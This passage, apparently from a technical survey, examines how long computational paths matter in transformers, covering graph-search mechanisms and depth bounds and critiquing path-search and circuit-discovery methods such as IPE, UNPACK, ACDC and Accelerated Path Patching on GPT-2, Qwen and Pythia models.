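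If none of the registers happens to hold a useful chain, the model falls back on a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. For each edge, they raise the logit of its first node and lower that of its second. These effects roughly cancel for most nodes inside the tree, while the logits of leaves are only lowered. The logit of a child of the current node isn't lowered, because the heads skip the edge that leads to it, but it is still raised if the child has children of its own.

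This is often enough, because a tree of 16 nodes with a very long path has few side branches. It also needs only two heads in sequence, one to combine the nodes of each edge and one to adjust the logits. The model therefore relies on long computational paths when the goal is a few edges away and partly on shorter ones when the goal is far away. Each correct step brings the goal one edge closer, so only the early steps of a long path through the tree need the registers or the heuristic.

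The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts listed them in random order. Preliminary observations suggested that the model uses similar mechanisms for other orders, but with different registers.

### How many layers a chain of links needs

Merging chains can in principle save far more layers than it does in this model. Suppose each node's position holds the node's parent. In one layer, every position can read from its parent's position and obtain the ancestor two edges up. In the next layer, it can read from that ancestor's position and obtain the one four edges up, and a third layer reaches the one eight edges up. Following k links this way takes about log₂ k layers, plus a few to set up the chains and read out the result.

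Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one head each are enough for a task they call k-hop induction. For this task, the model finds the last place where the current token occurred earlier, moves to the token after it, and repeats this k times. The model's width doesn't have to grow with k or prompt length. The proof assumes that the MLPs and the functions that produce queries, keys and values can compute anything at a single position, and that numerical precision grows slowly with prompt length.

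They also show, under stronger assumptions, that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k. The number of heads times the width has to be well below k, because a model wide enough to gather the whole prompt at one position could solve the task there. The proof also relies on an unproven conjecture that machines with limited memory need about log N rounds of communication to tell one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2.

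Their trained models fit the formula well. Models with four, five and six layers could follow up to 4, 8 and 16 links, respectively. The attention patterns also resembled the intermediate results in the proof, so the models seem to have learned to merge chains.

Merging works only if positions can compute their parts of the chain without the rest. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) constructs a task where a causal mask prevents this. The prompt contains L functions to apply one after another, and most steps also need an extra input that appears only at the end. Earlier positions can't attend to those inputs, so they can't combine the functions in advance. With the mask, a small model with L + 1 layers can solve the task, but a model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt length. Without the mask, about log L layers are enough.

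This lower bound doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it barely constrains models of realistic size. It rules out L layers only if the product of the number of heads, the head dimension and the bits of precision is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L), where n is the prompt length. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06.

The mask may also explain why the tree-search model doesn't double the length of its chains at every layer. In the prompts Brinkmann and colleagues analysed, "D F" comes before "B D", so the position of F can't attend to the edge that gives D's parent. Only positions near the end of the edge list can attend to enough edges to build long chains.

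Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a six-layer model without a causal mask on more general graphs, again with one head per layer. It learned to search up to 20 edges ahead almost perfectly. For 2,000 inputs, they traced which attention operations mattered and found chain merging in nearly all of them. Each position stores the set of nodes reachable from its own node, and each layer joins two such sets. The model often joined smaller sets than it could have, presumably because it had more layers than it needed.

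### What training finds

The theorems show what some choice of weights can do, but training may not find those weights. Saparov and colleagues found that an eight-layer model became less likely to learn the task as the graphs got larger, and that making models wider didn't solve the problem.

The training examples also affect what a transformer learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that decides whether two nodes are connected. With L layers, it can handle graphs whose connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart. The paper proves that it learns the general algorithm from graphs within this limit, while graphs beyond the limit push it towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. The tree-search model trained on paths both within and beyond its reach, and it learned backward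 chaining along with a heuristic about which nodes are leaves.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested whether models discover a chain when every training example has the same length. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central node. Given a goal at the end of one branch, the model has to name that branch's first node. A small eight-layer transformer learned this for branches of three edges but not four, and adding layers didn't help. Its attention moved from the goal back towards the centre through successive layers, as in the tree-search model.

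Large language models did somewhat better. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 32B managed five edges. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, managed seven with a few examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model only had to beat chance for one number of branches. Qwen 3 32B has far more than five layers, so its number of layers can't be the limit. Training on the final answer alone gives a model no credit for getting part of the chain right, which probably makes long chains hard to discover. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the steps, the models quickly learned to solve graphs with 20 edges.

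The errors suggest that the language models also work backwards from the goal. On branches longer than those in their training data, the fine-tuned models often named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the centre. Such nodes made up 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers. A chain that starts at the goal and stops too early would produce this error. However, the researchers examined attention only in the small transformer, so the mechanism in the language models remains a guess.

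### From synthetic tasks to text

The tree-search model is good evidence that training can make a long path decisive. But it was trained on only one task, so its layers could all be used for the same algorithm. A model trained on ordinary text has to use its layers for many tasks, and training may do little to encourage repeating one lookup in layer after layer.

Text models also have to follow links between facts stored in their weights, without a list of edges in the prompt to merge. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-2-sized models trained on invented facts and then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models found the intermediate people one by one in successive layers. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of links, and the paper gives a theoretical argument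 that this may be unavoidable.

In the larger of two datasets, learning three-link chains required ten times as many training questions as learning two-link chains, and four-link chains required a hundred times as many. The main reason was the number of possible combinations of relations. When the first two relations in a four-link question were always the same, the original amount of data was enough. Ordinary text may not contain enough examples of most combinations to teach a model such chains.

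Models trained on text don't show the same sequence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions with two to four links that GPT-J and Llama 3 answered correctly, and recorded the earliest layer at which a decoding method could identify each entity in the chain. At the last token of four-link questions, the method could identify Llama 3's final answer from about layer 4 on average, but the first intermediate entity only from about layer 19. If the model followed the links in order at that position, the intermediate entity should have appeared first. However, the decoding method can't show which of these representations the model used, and the model may have done some steps at earlier tokens.

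## A path search in GPT-2 small and Qwen 2.5

In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) search for paths through a language model using a method called Isolating Path Effects (IPE). It traces paths backwards from the logits and stops extending a path once its measured effect falls below a threshold. To keep the search manageable, they rely on "the empirical observation that longer paths tend to have diminishing influence". They attribute this to the fading contribution of individual components in the residual stream.

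They give no evidence or source for this observation, and they never plot a path's effect against its length. Their graphs only show how much the search finds at different thresholds. Later work doesn't seem to provide this evidence either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares IPE with rival methods on a common benchmark but doesn't break down any result by path length.

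*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) similarly states that a small set of relatively shallow paths often contributes most of the effect, and it does cite a source, Veit and colleagues. But Veit and colleagues measured training gradients in an image network, not effects on a language model's predictions.

Liu and colleagues come a little closer with a 12-block image transformer. They chose two blocks and grouped paths by whether they pass through an attention head in each one. Paths through a head in both blocks made a small net contribution because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. But a path that bypasses the heads in these two blocks can still pass through heads in the other ten, so the groups don't sort paths by length.

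### Path patching and edge patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Researchers usually apply the method backwards, first finding the components that affect the logits directly, then the components that affect those, and so on (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*).

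*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) follows this procedure for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. The last four MLPs and one attention head affected the logits directly. Tracing back through the MLPs one at a time led to the earlier heads that pick out the "32".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths. They redraw the network as a tree in which every path starts from its own copy of the input. For two blocks, this gives

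f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

All four copies normally hold the same text. If x₃ alone holds a different text, only the path through f₀ and then f₁ changes.

They used the method to test what induction heads take as input, on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter, and all other paths receive a different text. The hypothesis scores 100% if the loss stays the same at every token, and 0% if it does as badly as assuming that the induction heads don't matter. Their first hypothesis was that the token two induction heads copy reaches them straight from the embedding. This scored 64.1%. Adding the eight paths that go through a first-layer head at the same position raised the score to 86.2%. For the queries, the same addition raised the score from 48.7% to 72.6%.

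Paths with one more component therefore mattered considerably in this model, even for values, where Elhage and colleagues had found only a small marginal effect from all the virtual heads together. The two results may be compatible. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count any change in loss at each token, so an improvement at one token can't offset damage at another. Several of their first-layer heads also attend largely to their own token, so they pass on much the same information as the embedding. When those heads are given a different text, the induction heads receive conflicting information about which token to copy, which could do more harm than removing the longer paths.

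Edge patching scores one connection at a time. To test the edge from component u to component v, it replaces the part of v's input that comes from u with u's output on the counterfactual prompt, recomputes v and everything after it, and measures the change in the metric. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that this takes one run of the model per edge. The usual shortcut, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. This gives a linear estimate of the edge's effect without a separate run for each edge.

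Either way, the score mixes many paths, because u's output depends on everything before it and v's output affects everything after it. If we group the heads of GPT-2 small by layer, there are 24 blocks. A signal can reach block 10 in 2⁹ = 512 ways and get from block 20 to the logits in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so the edge from block 10 to block 20 lies on 8,192 paths, with lengths from 2 to 15. We can't tell from the edge's score whether it comes mainly from the short paths or the long ones.

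### How IPE isolates one path

Brunello and colleagues measure a single path by following one change along it. Suppose a path starts at a, passes through b and c, and ends at the logits. If the path is complete, a is the embedding. The components b and c compute the functions f_b and f_c, and in a normal run they receive the inputs x_b and x_c.

1. Remove a's output from the input to b. The change is Δ₁ = −(a's output).
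2. Recompute b alone and note how its output changes: Δ₂ = f_b(x_b + Δ₁) − f_b(x_b).
3. Add this change to the normal input of c and recompute c alone: Δ₃ = f_c(x_c + Δ₂) − f_c(x_c).
4. Add Δ₃ to the final residual stream and compare the new logits with the old ones.

For example, suppose b outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't, and its normal input is 1.6, of which 1.0 comes from a. Removing a's part lowers b's input to 0.6 and its output from 0.6 to 0, so Δ₂ is −0.6. If c multiplies its input by 0.5, its output changes by −0.3, so the path contributed 0.3 to the final stream. Throughout, c still receives a's output directly and through any components other than b.

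The counterfactual version differs only in the first step. Instead of removing a's output, it replaces it with a's output on another prompt.

IPE recomputes each component in full, so a change in a head's input can also change where that head attends. The ablation of the two-layer model could not capture this effect.

Components off the path don't respond to the change. This reduces computation, since only the components on the path have to run again, and it keeps other paths out of the score. But the IPE score doesn't measure the effect of removing a component from the working model, because it leaves out any compensation by other components. Liu and colleagues mention evidence that when researchers ablate one head in a language model, others often compensate, so a head can have a large direct contribution and almost no net effect.

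The path scores needn't sum to the total effect either. If a neuron responds only when two paths act together, IPE gives each path full credit for the neuron's output.

### The backward search

The search builds paths from the logits towards the embedding:

1. List the embedding and every component as possible last stops before the logits.
2. Measure what happens when each one's output disappears from the final stream, and keep those with an effect at or above the threshold.
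3. Extend each remaining partial path by every possible earlier component, and measure the longer paths with the calculation above.
4. Save any path that reaches the embedding, and continue until no partial paths are left.

The score of a partial path covers the whole output of its earliest component, whatever produced that output. When Brunello and colleagues drop a partial path, they assume that none of its completions contributes more than it does. This assumption is the pruning bound, and per-path decay doesn't imply it because completions can cancel each other out. Brunello and colleagues report that the search usually ends well before the maximum path length, but this doesn't test the assumption, since they never measure the completions of the paths they drop.

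The threshold also removes every path with a negative score, however large. Brunello and colleagues wanted only paths that raise the logit of the correct token, so they excluded the heads known to lower that logit from the circuit they compared against.

The paper also mentions a limit on path length, typically equal to the number of layers. Length is the number of connections, not components, so the direct path has length one. In GPT-2 small, a limit of 12 connections would allow at most 11 components. Paths within that limit make up only about 0.25% of all paths if each head counts separately. The paper's pseudocode has no such limit, so the limit may not have affected the results.

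Searching forwards from the embedding seems more natural, because the search could reuse the change at the end of a partial path for all its extensions. But a path that hasn't yet reached the logits is hard to score. Its effect depends on everything downstream, so an exact score would need a complete run of the model. Brunello and colleagues tried to estimate the effect with gradients, but the estimates were poor, especially in the lower layers, where a forward search would first rely on them.

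Liu and colleagues do search forwards. They first sweep backwards through the network and record, for each neuron, the largest product of slopes along any route from it to the output. They do this at each step from the baseline to the real input, and combine the results with the partial path's slopes to get the ceiling on its completions. This works because each neuron passes on a single number. Attention heads and MLPs pass on vectors, and IPE measures large changes instead of slopes, so the same ceiling wouldn't apply to it.

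### Indirect object identification

Brunello and colleagues tested the search on the task that Wang and colleagues had studied. The prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the model should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main chain works like this:

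1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. These include duplicate-token heads and induction heads. The induction heads in turn rely on earlier previous-token heads.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads read this information through their values. (S stands for the subject, John.)
3. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
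4. The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the logits.

The longest version of this chain passes through four heads in order: a previous-token head, an induction head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. The name "Mary" passes through only the name mover. As in the tree-search model, a short path carries the copied answer, and a longer path determines what the last head copies. A search limited to paths through one head would find the copying but not why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John".

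With a threshold of 0.0001 (10⁻⁴), IPE found 97.5% of the known circuit's nodes and 47.6% of its edges. The threshold applies to a score called the indirect effect, which averages two relative changes in probability. Suppose replacing a path lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises that of the name the counterfactual prompt calls for from 0.01 to 0.03. The correct name contributes 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 and the other name 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the score is 1.1, or 11,000 times the threshold. (The description of this experiment mentions ablation and a logit difference instead, so it isn't entirely clear which version of IPE produced the two percentages.)

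The search recovered nearly all the nodes, which suggests that effects along this chain don't fade too fast for a search with a very low threshold to find the early heads. But a low threshold also lets in many other components, and the 97.5% figure doesn't account for these false positives. A node counts as found if it lies on any path the search keeps, so a previous-token head could count even if the search didn't keep the four-head chain.

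Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower figure for edges to the much larger number of possible edges. Pruning could also contribute. If it did, the missing edges should mostly be far from the logits, because a path has to pass the threshold several times before the search reaches them. Brunello and colleagues don't say where the missing edges are.

### Results on the benchmark

Arad and colleagues graded circuits by how well a model performs when it keeps only some of its edges and the others carry signals from the counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit is

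(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the counterfactual one, and the empty circuit has no original signals left. If m is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit, a circuit with an m of 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components working against the correct answer might reach an m of 12, for a faithfulness of 2.

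The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, estimated from nine sizes between 0.1% and 50% of the model. It can exceed 1 because a circuit's output can favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model's does. In the table's multiple-choice task, the model must name the colour of an object just described in the prompt.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
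|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| IPE with ablation | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| IPE with counterfactuals | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The counterfactual version of IPE was among the best methods on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen 2.5 it barely beat a random choice of edges in the name task. On a second measure, the distance between the circuits' behaviour and the full model's (0 is perfect), it scored 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen.

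The benchmark grades edges rather than paths, so Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by adding up the scores of all the paths that use it. This may be why isolating paths brought no advantage over ordinary edge patching, which scored slightly higher on GPT-2 even though each of its scores mixes many paths.

### Why the search did badly on Qwen

Brunello and colleagues suspect that they searched too little. As they lowered the threshold on GPT-2, the numbers of nodes, edges and paths found grew exponentially, as did the computation required. The search also had to find more and more paths for each new edge, because many of the new paths reused edges it had already found. Qwen 2.5 0.5B has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small, with 14 heads per layer. If each head counts separately, Qwen has about 10³⁵ paths, compared with about 10¹⁷ in GPT-2 small.

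This explanation is plausible because the benchmark favors methods that score many edges. On a linear scale of circuit size, the range from 20% to 50% counts for more than all smaller sizes combined. If IPE had scored only a few percent of Qwen's edges, its scores could not have been used to choose the rest.

A better test of the decay assumption on Qwen than lowering the threshold would be to measure a random sample of completions of the partial paths that the search dropped, using the same calculation. If nearly all fell below the threshold, the pruning bound would have held for them, and the search would have needed to include more weak paths. If a substantial number exceeded it, the search would have discarded paths that it should have kept. Lowering the threshold wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the score should improve in both.

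A plot of effect against length for both models would also help. The sample would have to be independent of the search, like the random paths that Veit and colleagues used. IPE finds a long path only if it passes the threshold more times than a short one must, so a sample of the paths it found would miss long paths with weak early segments.

Pruning may not explain the low score, though. Edge attribution patching scores every edge and prunes no paths, yet it got only 0.26 on the same task. Adding up IPE's path scores could also give misleading edge scores when paths interact. And the search-budget explanation doesn't obviously account for why the counterfactual version scored about three times as high as ablation on GPT-2 but no better on Qwen.

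### UNPACK and the Pythia models

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a different method for tracing paths. UNPACK runs the model once and keeps its attention weights and neuron activations fixed. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the target logit, called credit, and passes this back to earlier components in proportion to what each supplied. At an attention head, the credit is split equally among the query, key and value.

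Unlike the ablation with frozen patterns in the two-layer model, UNPACK gives credit to the components that determine where a head attends. But its scores measure how much each component contributed to the computation that took place, and a large contribution doesn't show that the component is necessary. Heads in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained a repeated name.

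The equal split also makes credit decay with path length by design. A path that enters each head through one particular branch loses two thirds of its credit there. After six heads, at most 1/729 is usually left, and after seven, 1/2,187. A starting credit of 1 has then fallen below 0.001, the level at which UNPACK stops listing individual paths. (When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the method can enlarge a credit by up to a quarter at each division, which offsets some of the loss.)

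MLPs can end a path even sooner, because UNPACK applies the same cutoff to each neuron. If a credit of 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 neurons of an MLP in GPT-2 small, each would receive about 0.0003 and the path would stop there. Chen, Plaat and van Stein acknowledge that the cutoff can miss weak routes in deeper models. They don't report results by path length, and the built-in decay would keep such results from being an independent test.

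They do confirm the links in the name circuit of GPT-2 small. Excluding first-layer heads, S-inhibition heads were typically the strongest input to the name movers' queries. Duplicate-token and induction heads ranked first and second among the inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values, and previous-token heads ranked third among the inputs to the induction heads' keys. However, they restarted the trace at the receiving head for each link, so the results show that each link is strong compared with the head's other inputs, but not how much credit remains over the whole chain from the logits.

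In the greater-than task, MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9, but it ranked fourth for MLP 10 and 39th for MLP 11. Its rank fell with distance, but these are all single edges that differ in how many layers they skip, so the decline doesn't show that paths through more components are weaker. MLP 8 might instead affect MLP 11 through MLPs 9 and 10, which would be a longer path.

The tests on larger models don't settle the question either, because Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested individual paths only on GPT-2 small. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, UNPACK's scores for how strongly a component directly affects later ones agreed well with the damage from cutting its connections. The rank correlations within a layer averaged between 0.72 and 0.96.

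For the Pythia models, they also added up the credit reaching each input token over all paths, without a cutoff. When the target was the repeated name, its second occurrence received less credit than its first at every model size, as would be expected from a suppression mechanism. The gap was 25 percentage points in the smallest model, 81 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 63 in the largest, with no steady trend. These totals combine paths of every length, so they can't show whether the larger models suppress the name through longer paths.

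## How pruning a search can discard long paths that matter

Brunello and colleagues rely on the pruning bound to decide which partial paths to extend. If s(p) is the measured effect of a partial path p, the bound is

|s(c)| ≤ |s(p)| for every completion c of p

A path through ten components contains ten partial paths, from the last component alone up to all ten. If any of the shorter ones scores too low, the search discards the whole path, even if the whole path would have scored high.

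### When the bound holds

With linear components and a linear score, a partial path's effect is the sum of its completions' effects, because the output of its earliest component is the sum of the contributions from all routes into that component. If the completions' effects share a sign, none can be larger in magnitude than the sum, so the bound holds. If the signs differ, the bound may or may not hold. Effects of +5, +2 and −1 add up to 6, which is larger than any of them, but effects of +5 and −4 add up to 1, which is smaller in magnitude than either.

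Decay with length doesn't prevent these losses, because it concerns the size of paths' effects and not their signs. Suppose longer paths are always weaker, and a partial path has 100 completions of equal length and effect size, with random signs. Their effects cancel exactly in about 8% of cases. A path that had to pass ten independent tests of this kind would fail at least one of them more than half the time. A search that keeps only positive scores, as IPE does, would discard the partial path much more often. Even if the completion we want is positive, the other 99 bring the total to zero or below in half of all cases. Signs in a trained model are not random, so these figures are only an illustration, but showing that effects shrink on average doesn't rule out such losses.

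### Four ways to lose a path

Suppose the partial path from a component B to the logits has two completions, with effects of +5 and −4.9. These effects nearly cancel, so the partial path has an effect of only 0.1. A search with a threshold of 0.5 drops B and measures neither completion.

On this prompt, leaving out both paths changes the output very little. But if the positive path carries information from one name and the negative path from another, a prompt that changes only the positive path's name could stop their effects from cancelling. Counterfactual patching with such a prompt would give B a large score, while ablation would give it a small one.

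A backward search can succeed even when effects cancel. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) borrows an example from Aaron Mueller in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Removing the boulder has no effect, because the hiker would have survived anyway. Hiding it from the hiker while it keeps rolling has a large effect, and isolating a path makes this second kind of change. A search that starts from the hiker's survival finds that ducking mattered, and then that the boulder caused the ducking. The search would fail only if opposing effects met at a component it had to pass through, as they do at B.

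A pruned search can miss a large effect that is diluted across many paths. Suppose a partial path has an effect of 1.0, split equally among 50 completions, and the threshold is 0.05. The partial path passes, but each completion has an effect of only 0.02, so the search returns none of them. It loses the whole effect even though the pruning bound holds.

Long paths are especially prone to dilution because the number of routes multiplies with depth. If each head counts separately, a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about five trillion routes leading to it from the embedding. The result also depends on whether the search scores individual heads or whole attention blocks. Twelve heads that contribute 0.02 each would all fall below the threshold, but as a single attention block they would pass with 0.24. A search could at least report where it stopped by listing the partial paths that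 passed but had no extension that also passed.

A search that tests inputs one at a time can discard redundant inputs that matter together. Suppose B outputs min(1, a + b), and the inputs a and b are both 1. Removing B lowers its output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps B. Removing a alone leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and so does removing b alone. The search therefore drops both inputs, although removing them together would have the same effect as removing B.

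*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate. It distinguishes OR gates from AND gates, which need both inputs, and ADDER gates, which sum them. Simple versions of the three respond differently to removing an input and to restoring one after both are gone:

| Gate | Output B | Change from removing a | Change from restoring only a |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 |
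| AND | max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | a + b | 1 | 1 |

According to the paper, existing methods recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. Removing inputs in every combination would recover complete OR gates too, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. The paper proposes combining removal with restoration, since each detects inputs that the other misses.

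Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested three connections along one path in GPT-2 on the task of choosing between two names. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A search that tests one connection at a time would rate all three as unimportant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence of redundancy in a larger model, Llama-2 7B, where several interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

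Pruning can discard a path that matters when the path runs through a component that outputs 0. Let B = max(0, a − b), again with both inputs at 1. B outputs 0, so removing it changes nothing, and the search drops the partial path that starts at B. But removing b would raise B's output to 1, so the longer path from b through B has an effect of size 1. IPE's calculation would detect this effect if the search measured the longer path.

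The backup heads in GPT-2 small behave somewhat like this, because they contribute little to the choice of name until somebody removes the main name-mover heads. Counterfactual patching can reveal a silent component if b is 0 on the other prompt, because B then outputs 1 there.

The ablation and counterfactual versions of IPE found partly different components. Brunello and colleagues report that the two versions together recovered every node of the known name circuit, as we would expect if each missed nodes that the other could detect. However, combining them also produces more false positives.

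### What different searches can lose

A search with a fixed threshold can lose paths in all four examples, and the computation needed to prevent this by lowering the threshold grows exponentially. Other searches use different rules to choose which paths to discard.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) use a greedy search as part of Observable Propagation, a method for finding the directions in the residual stream that a model uses for a task. They first find the k strongest paths with a single connection. They then extend each of these backwards in the k best ways, keep the k strongest of the k² results, and repeat until the paths reach the desired length. The search takes O(nk(pm + m log m)) time, where n is the number of rounds, m is the number of components and p is the time needed to measure one path.

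This makes the number of measurements predictable. GPT-Neo 1.3B, the model in the study, has 24 layers with 16 heads and one MLP each, or 408 components. With k = 10, three rounds take about 12,000 measurements, and each further round adds about 4,000.

The greedy search also compares paths only with others of the same length, so a long path doesn't have to be as strong as a short one to be kept. In the dilution example, the search would keep up to k of the 50 weak completions. But it drops every path ranked below the top k, even if the effect is large. The cancelling and silent components would be kept only if fewer than k others scored higher.

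Dunefsky and Cohan used path patching on GPT-Neo to find a path through three attention heads, in layers 6, 9 and 13, that helps the model choose between "she" and "he". On a set of artificial prompts, the direction this path reads from the residual stream accounted for about 94% of the variation in the model's preference between the two pronouns. This shows that a path of length three can depend on information relevant to the model's choice, but not how much the path contributes to that choice, because the model can use the same direction along other paths.

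A best-first search always extends the strongest partial path it has found so far. If the pruning bound holds, the search finds complete paths in order of strength, because no partial path left in the queue can lead to a stronger one. The ceilings that Liu and colleagues compute give the same guarantee without the bound. If the search uses measured effects instead, the guarantee fails whenever the bound does. The cancelling and silent components would then be at the end of the queue, and the search would normally stop before reaching them.

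Brunello and colleagues also tried a best-first search and a search that keeps the K best extensions at each depth. In limited tests, these seemed to perform about as well as the fixed threshold. This is weak support for the bound, because all three methods rank partial paths by the same kind of score and would tend to discard the same ones.

#### Pruning the graph first

Chen, Yang and colleagues remove connections before they look at paths. In the 2024 version of their method, they divide each layer of GPT-2 small into units, such as one head or one head followed by the MLP. They then go through the connections between units one at a time, deleting each one if the model's top prediction stays the same without it. For L layers with N units each, the number of model runs grows as L²N². With 12 layers and 25 units per layer, testing every pair of units in different layers takes 41,250 runs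 for a single text.

The search runs on three versions of each text: the original, one without the pattern being studied, and one with only the last token. A path's score is the share of texts in which it survives on the original but on neither of the others. Paths that pass a cutoff, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, are called "skill paths".

This score measures how often a path survives, not how strong it is. It can also hide redundancy. If two routes do the same job, sequential deletion removes one and then has to keep the other. If each route survives on about half the texts, both score about 0.5 and fail the cutoff, even though the model needs one of them every time. Chen, Yang and colleagues say their last step avoids this problem because it considers all paths simultaneously, but it can't restore connections that pruning has already deleted.

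It is unclear how much the order of deletion affects which connections remain. In one study, changing the order of a breadth-first search left almost the same connections. Chen, Jin and colleagues got a different result with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which also deletes connections one at a time. They changed only the order of the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every circuit.

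Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use ACDC for the pruning step in *Skill Path*, the published version of the method. They note that skill paths alone can't reproduce the model's output, because the paths exclude other influences on the prediction by design. In their main check, removing the skill paths brought accuracy close to zero. Removing 500 random paths left it between 18% and 30%. So the paths they keep matter, but this doesn't show whether the discarded ones do.

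#### Removing heads first

Accelerated Path Patching, which Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduce in *APP*, removes whole heads before the search begins. It scores each head in two ways, one using its weights and activations and the other using how much its activations differ between the original and altered prompts. It then runs ordinary path patching on the heads that pass either test. The pruning cut the number of heads to search by 56% on average, and the full method took 60% to 93% less computation than ordinary path patching.

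Removing a head also removes every path through it. Neither score measures the head's effect on the answer, so the first stage can discard a head that path patching would have kept. On the name task, the method found 86% of the heads that path patching found in GPT-2 small, but only 48% in GPT-2 Large. In the larger model, the share of the original logit difference that the circuit preserved fell from 93% to 68%.

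The path-patching stage also has a stricter threshold for earlier layers. A head's effect must exceed the average by more than K + 2/√(lH) standard deviations, where l is the head's layer and H is the number of heads per layer. In GPT-2 small with K = 1, the threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations in layer 1 and 1.2 in layer 11. Andersen and colleagues chose this so that heads further from the receiving component would need a larger effect. A circuit with few early heads may therefore reflect the threshold, so it isn't evidence that longer paths are weaker.

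### Why a faithful circuit can still leave paths out

If the remaining circuit still reproduces the model's behaviour, the discarded paths had little net effect for the prompts and measure that the researcher used. That result is enough to justify all these shortcuts for some purposes, such as making a smaller model for one narrow task.

The defence is weaker if the aim is to find out which paths the model uses. On a task about predicting "she" or "he", Accelerated Path Patching recovered only about a third of the heads that ordinary path patching found in GPT-2 Large, yet its circuit preserved more of the logit difference (80% compared with 74%). Two circuits can therefore score about the same even when most of their heads differ.

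Chen, Jin and colleagues deliberately looked for such pairs. They searched for "sheaves", sets of connections that can do a task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised each new sheaf for reusing connections from earlier ones. On the name task in GPT-2, they found two sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both always ranked the right name higher, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two sheaves.

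They describe this overlap as close to chance. Their figures imply about 32,500 possible connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. An overlap of 96 is about twice that, though still very small.

Twenty sheaves had just 11 connections in common, but twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share none. The 11 connections were also over 90% accurate on their own. So the sheaves share some common core, even if most of each sheaf is replaceable.

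Three of those 11 connections, the same three as in the redundancy example, together reached 86.7% accuracy. They form a single path from the embedding through the first MLP and one late head to the logits. If we took this circuit as the explanation, we would conclude that the task needs only one path of length two.

It probably works differently from the intact model. The head receives information through its values but none through its queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every token. In a prompt with "Mary" once and "John" twice, it would then pick up "John" twice as strongly as "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. It would therefore lower "John" more than "Mary" and produce the right answer based on how often each name appears. The chain of four heads in the known circuit, which directs attention away from "John", would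 play no part.

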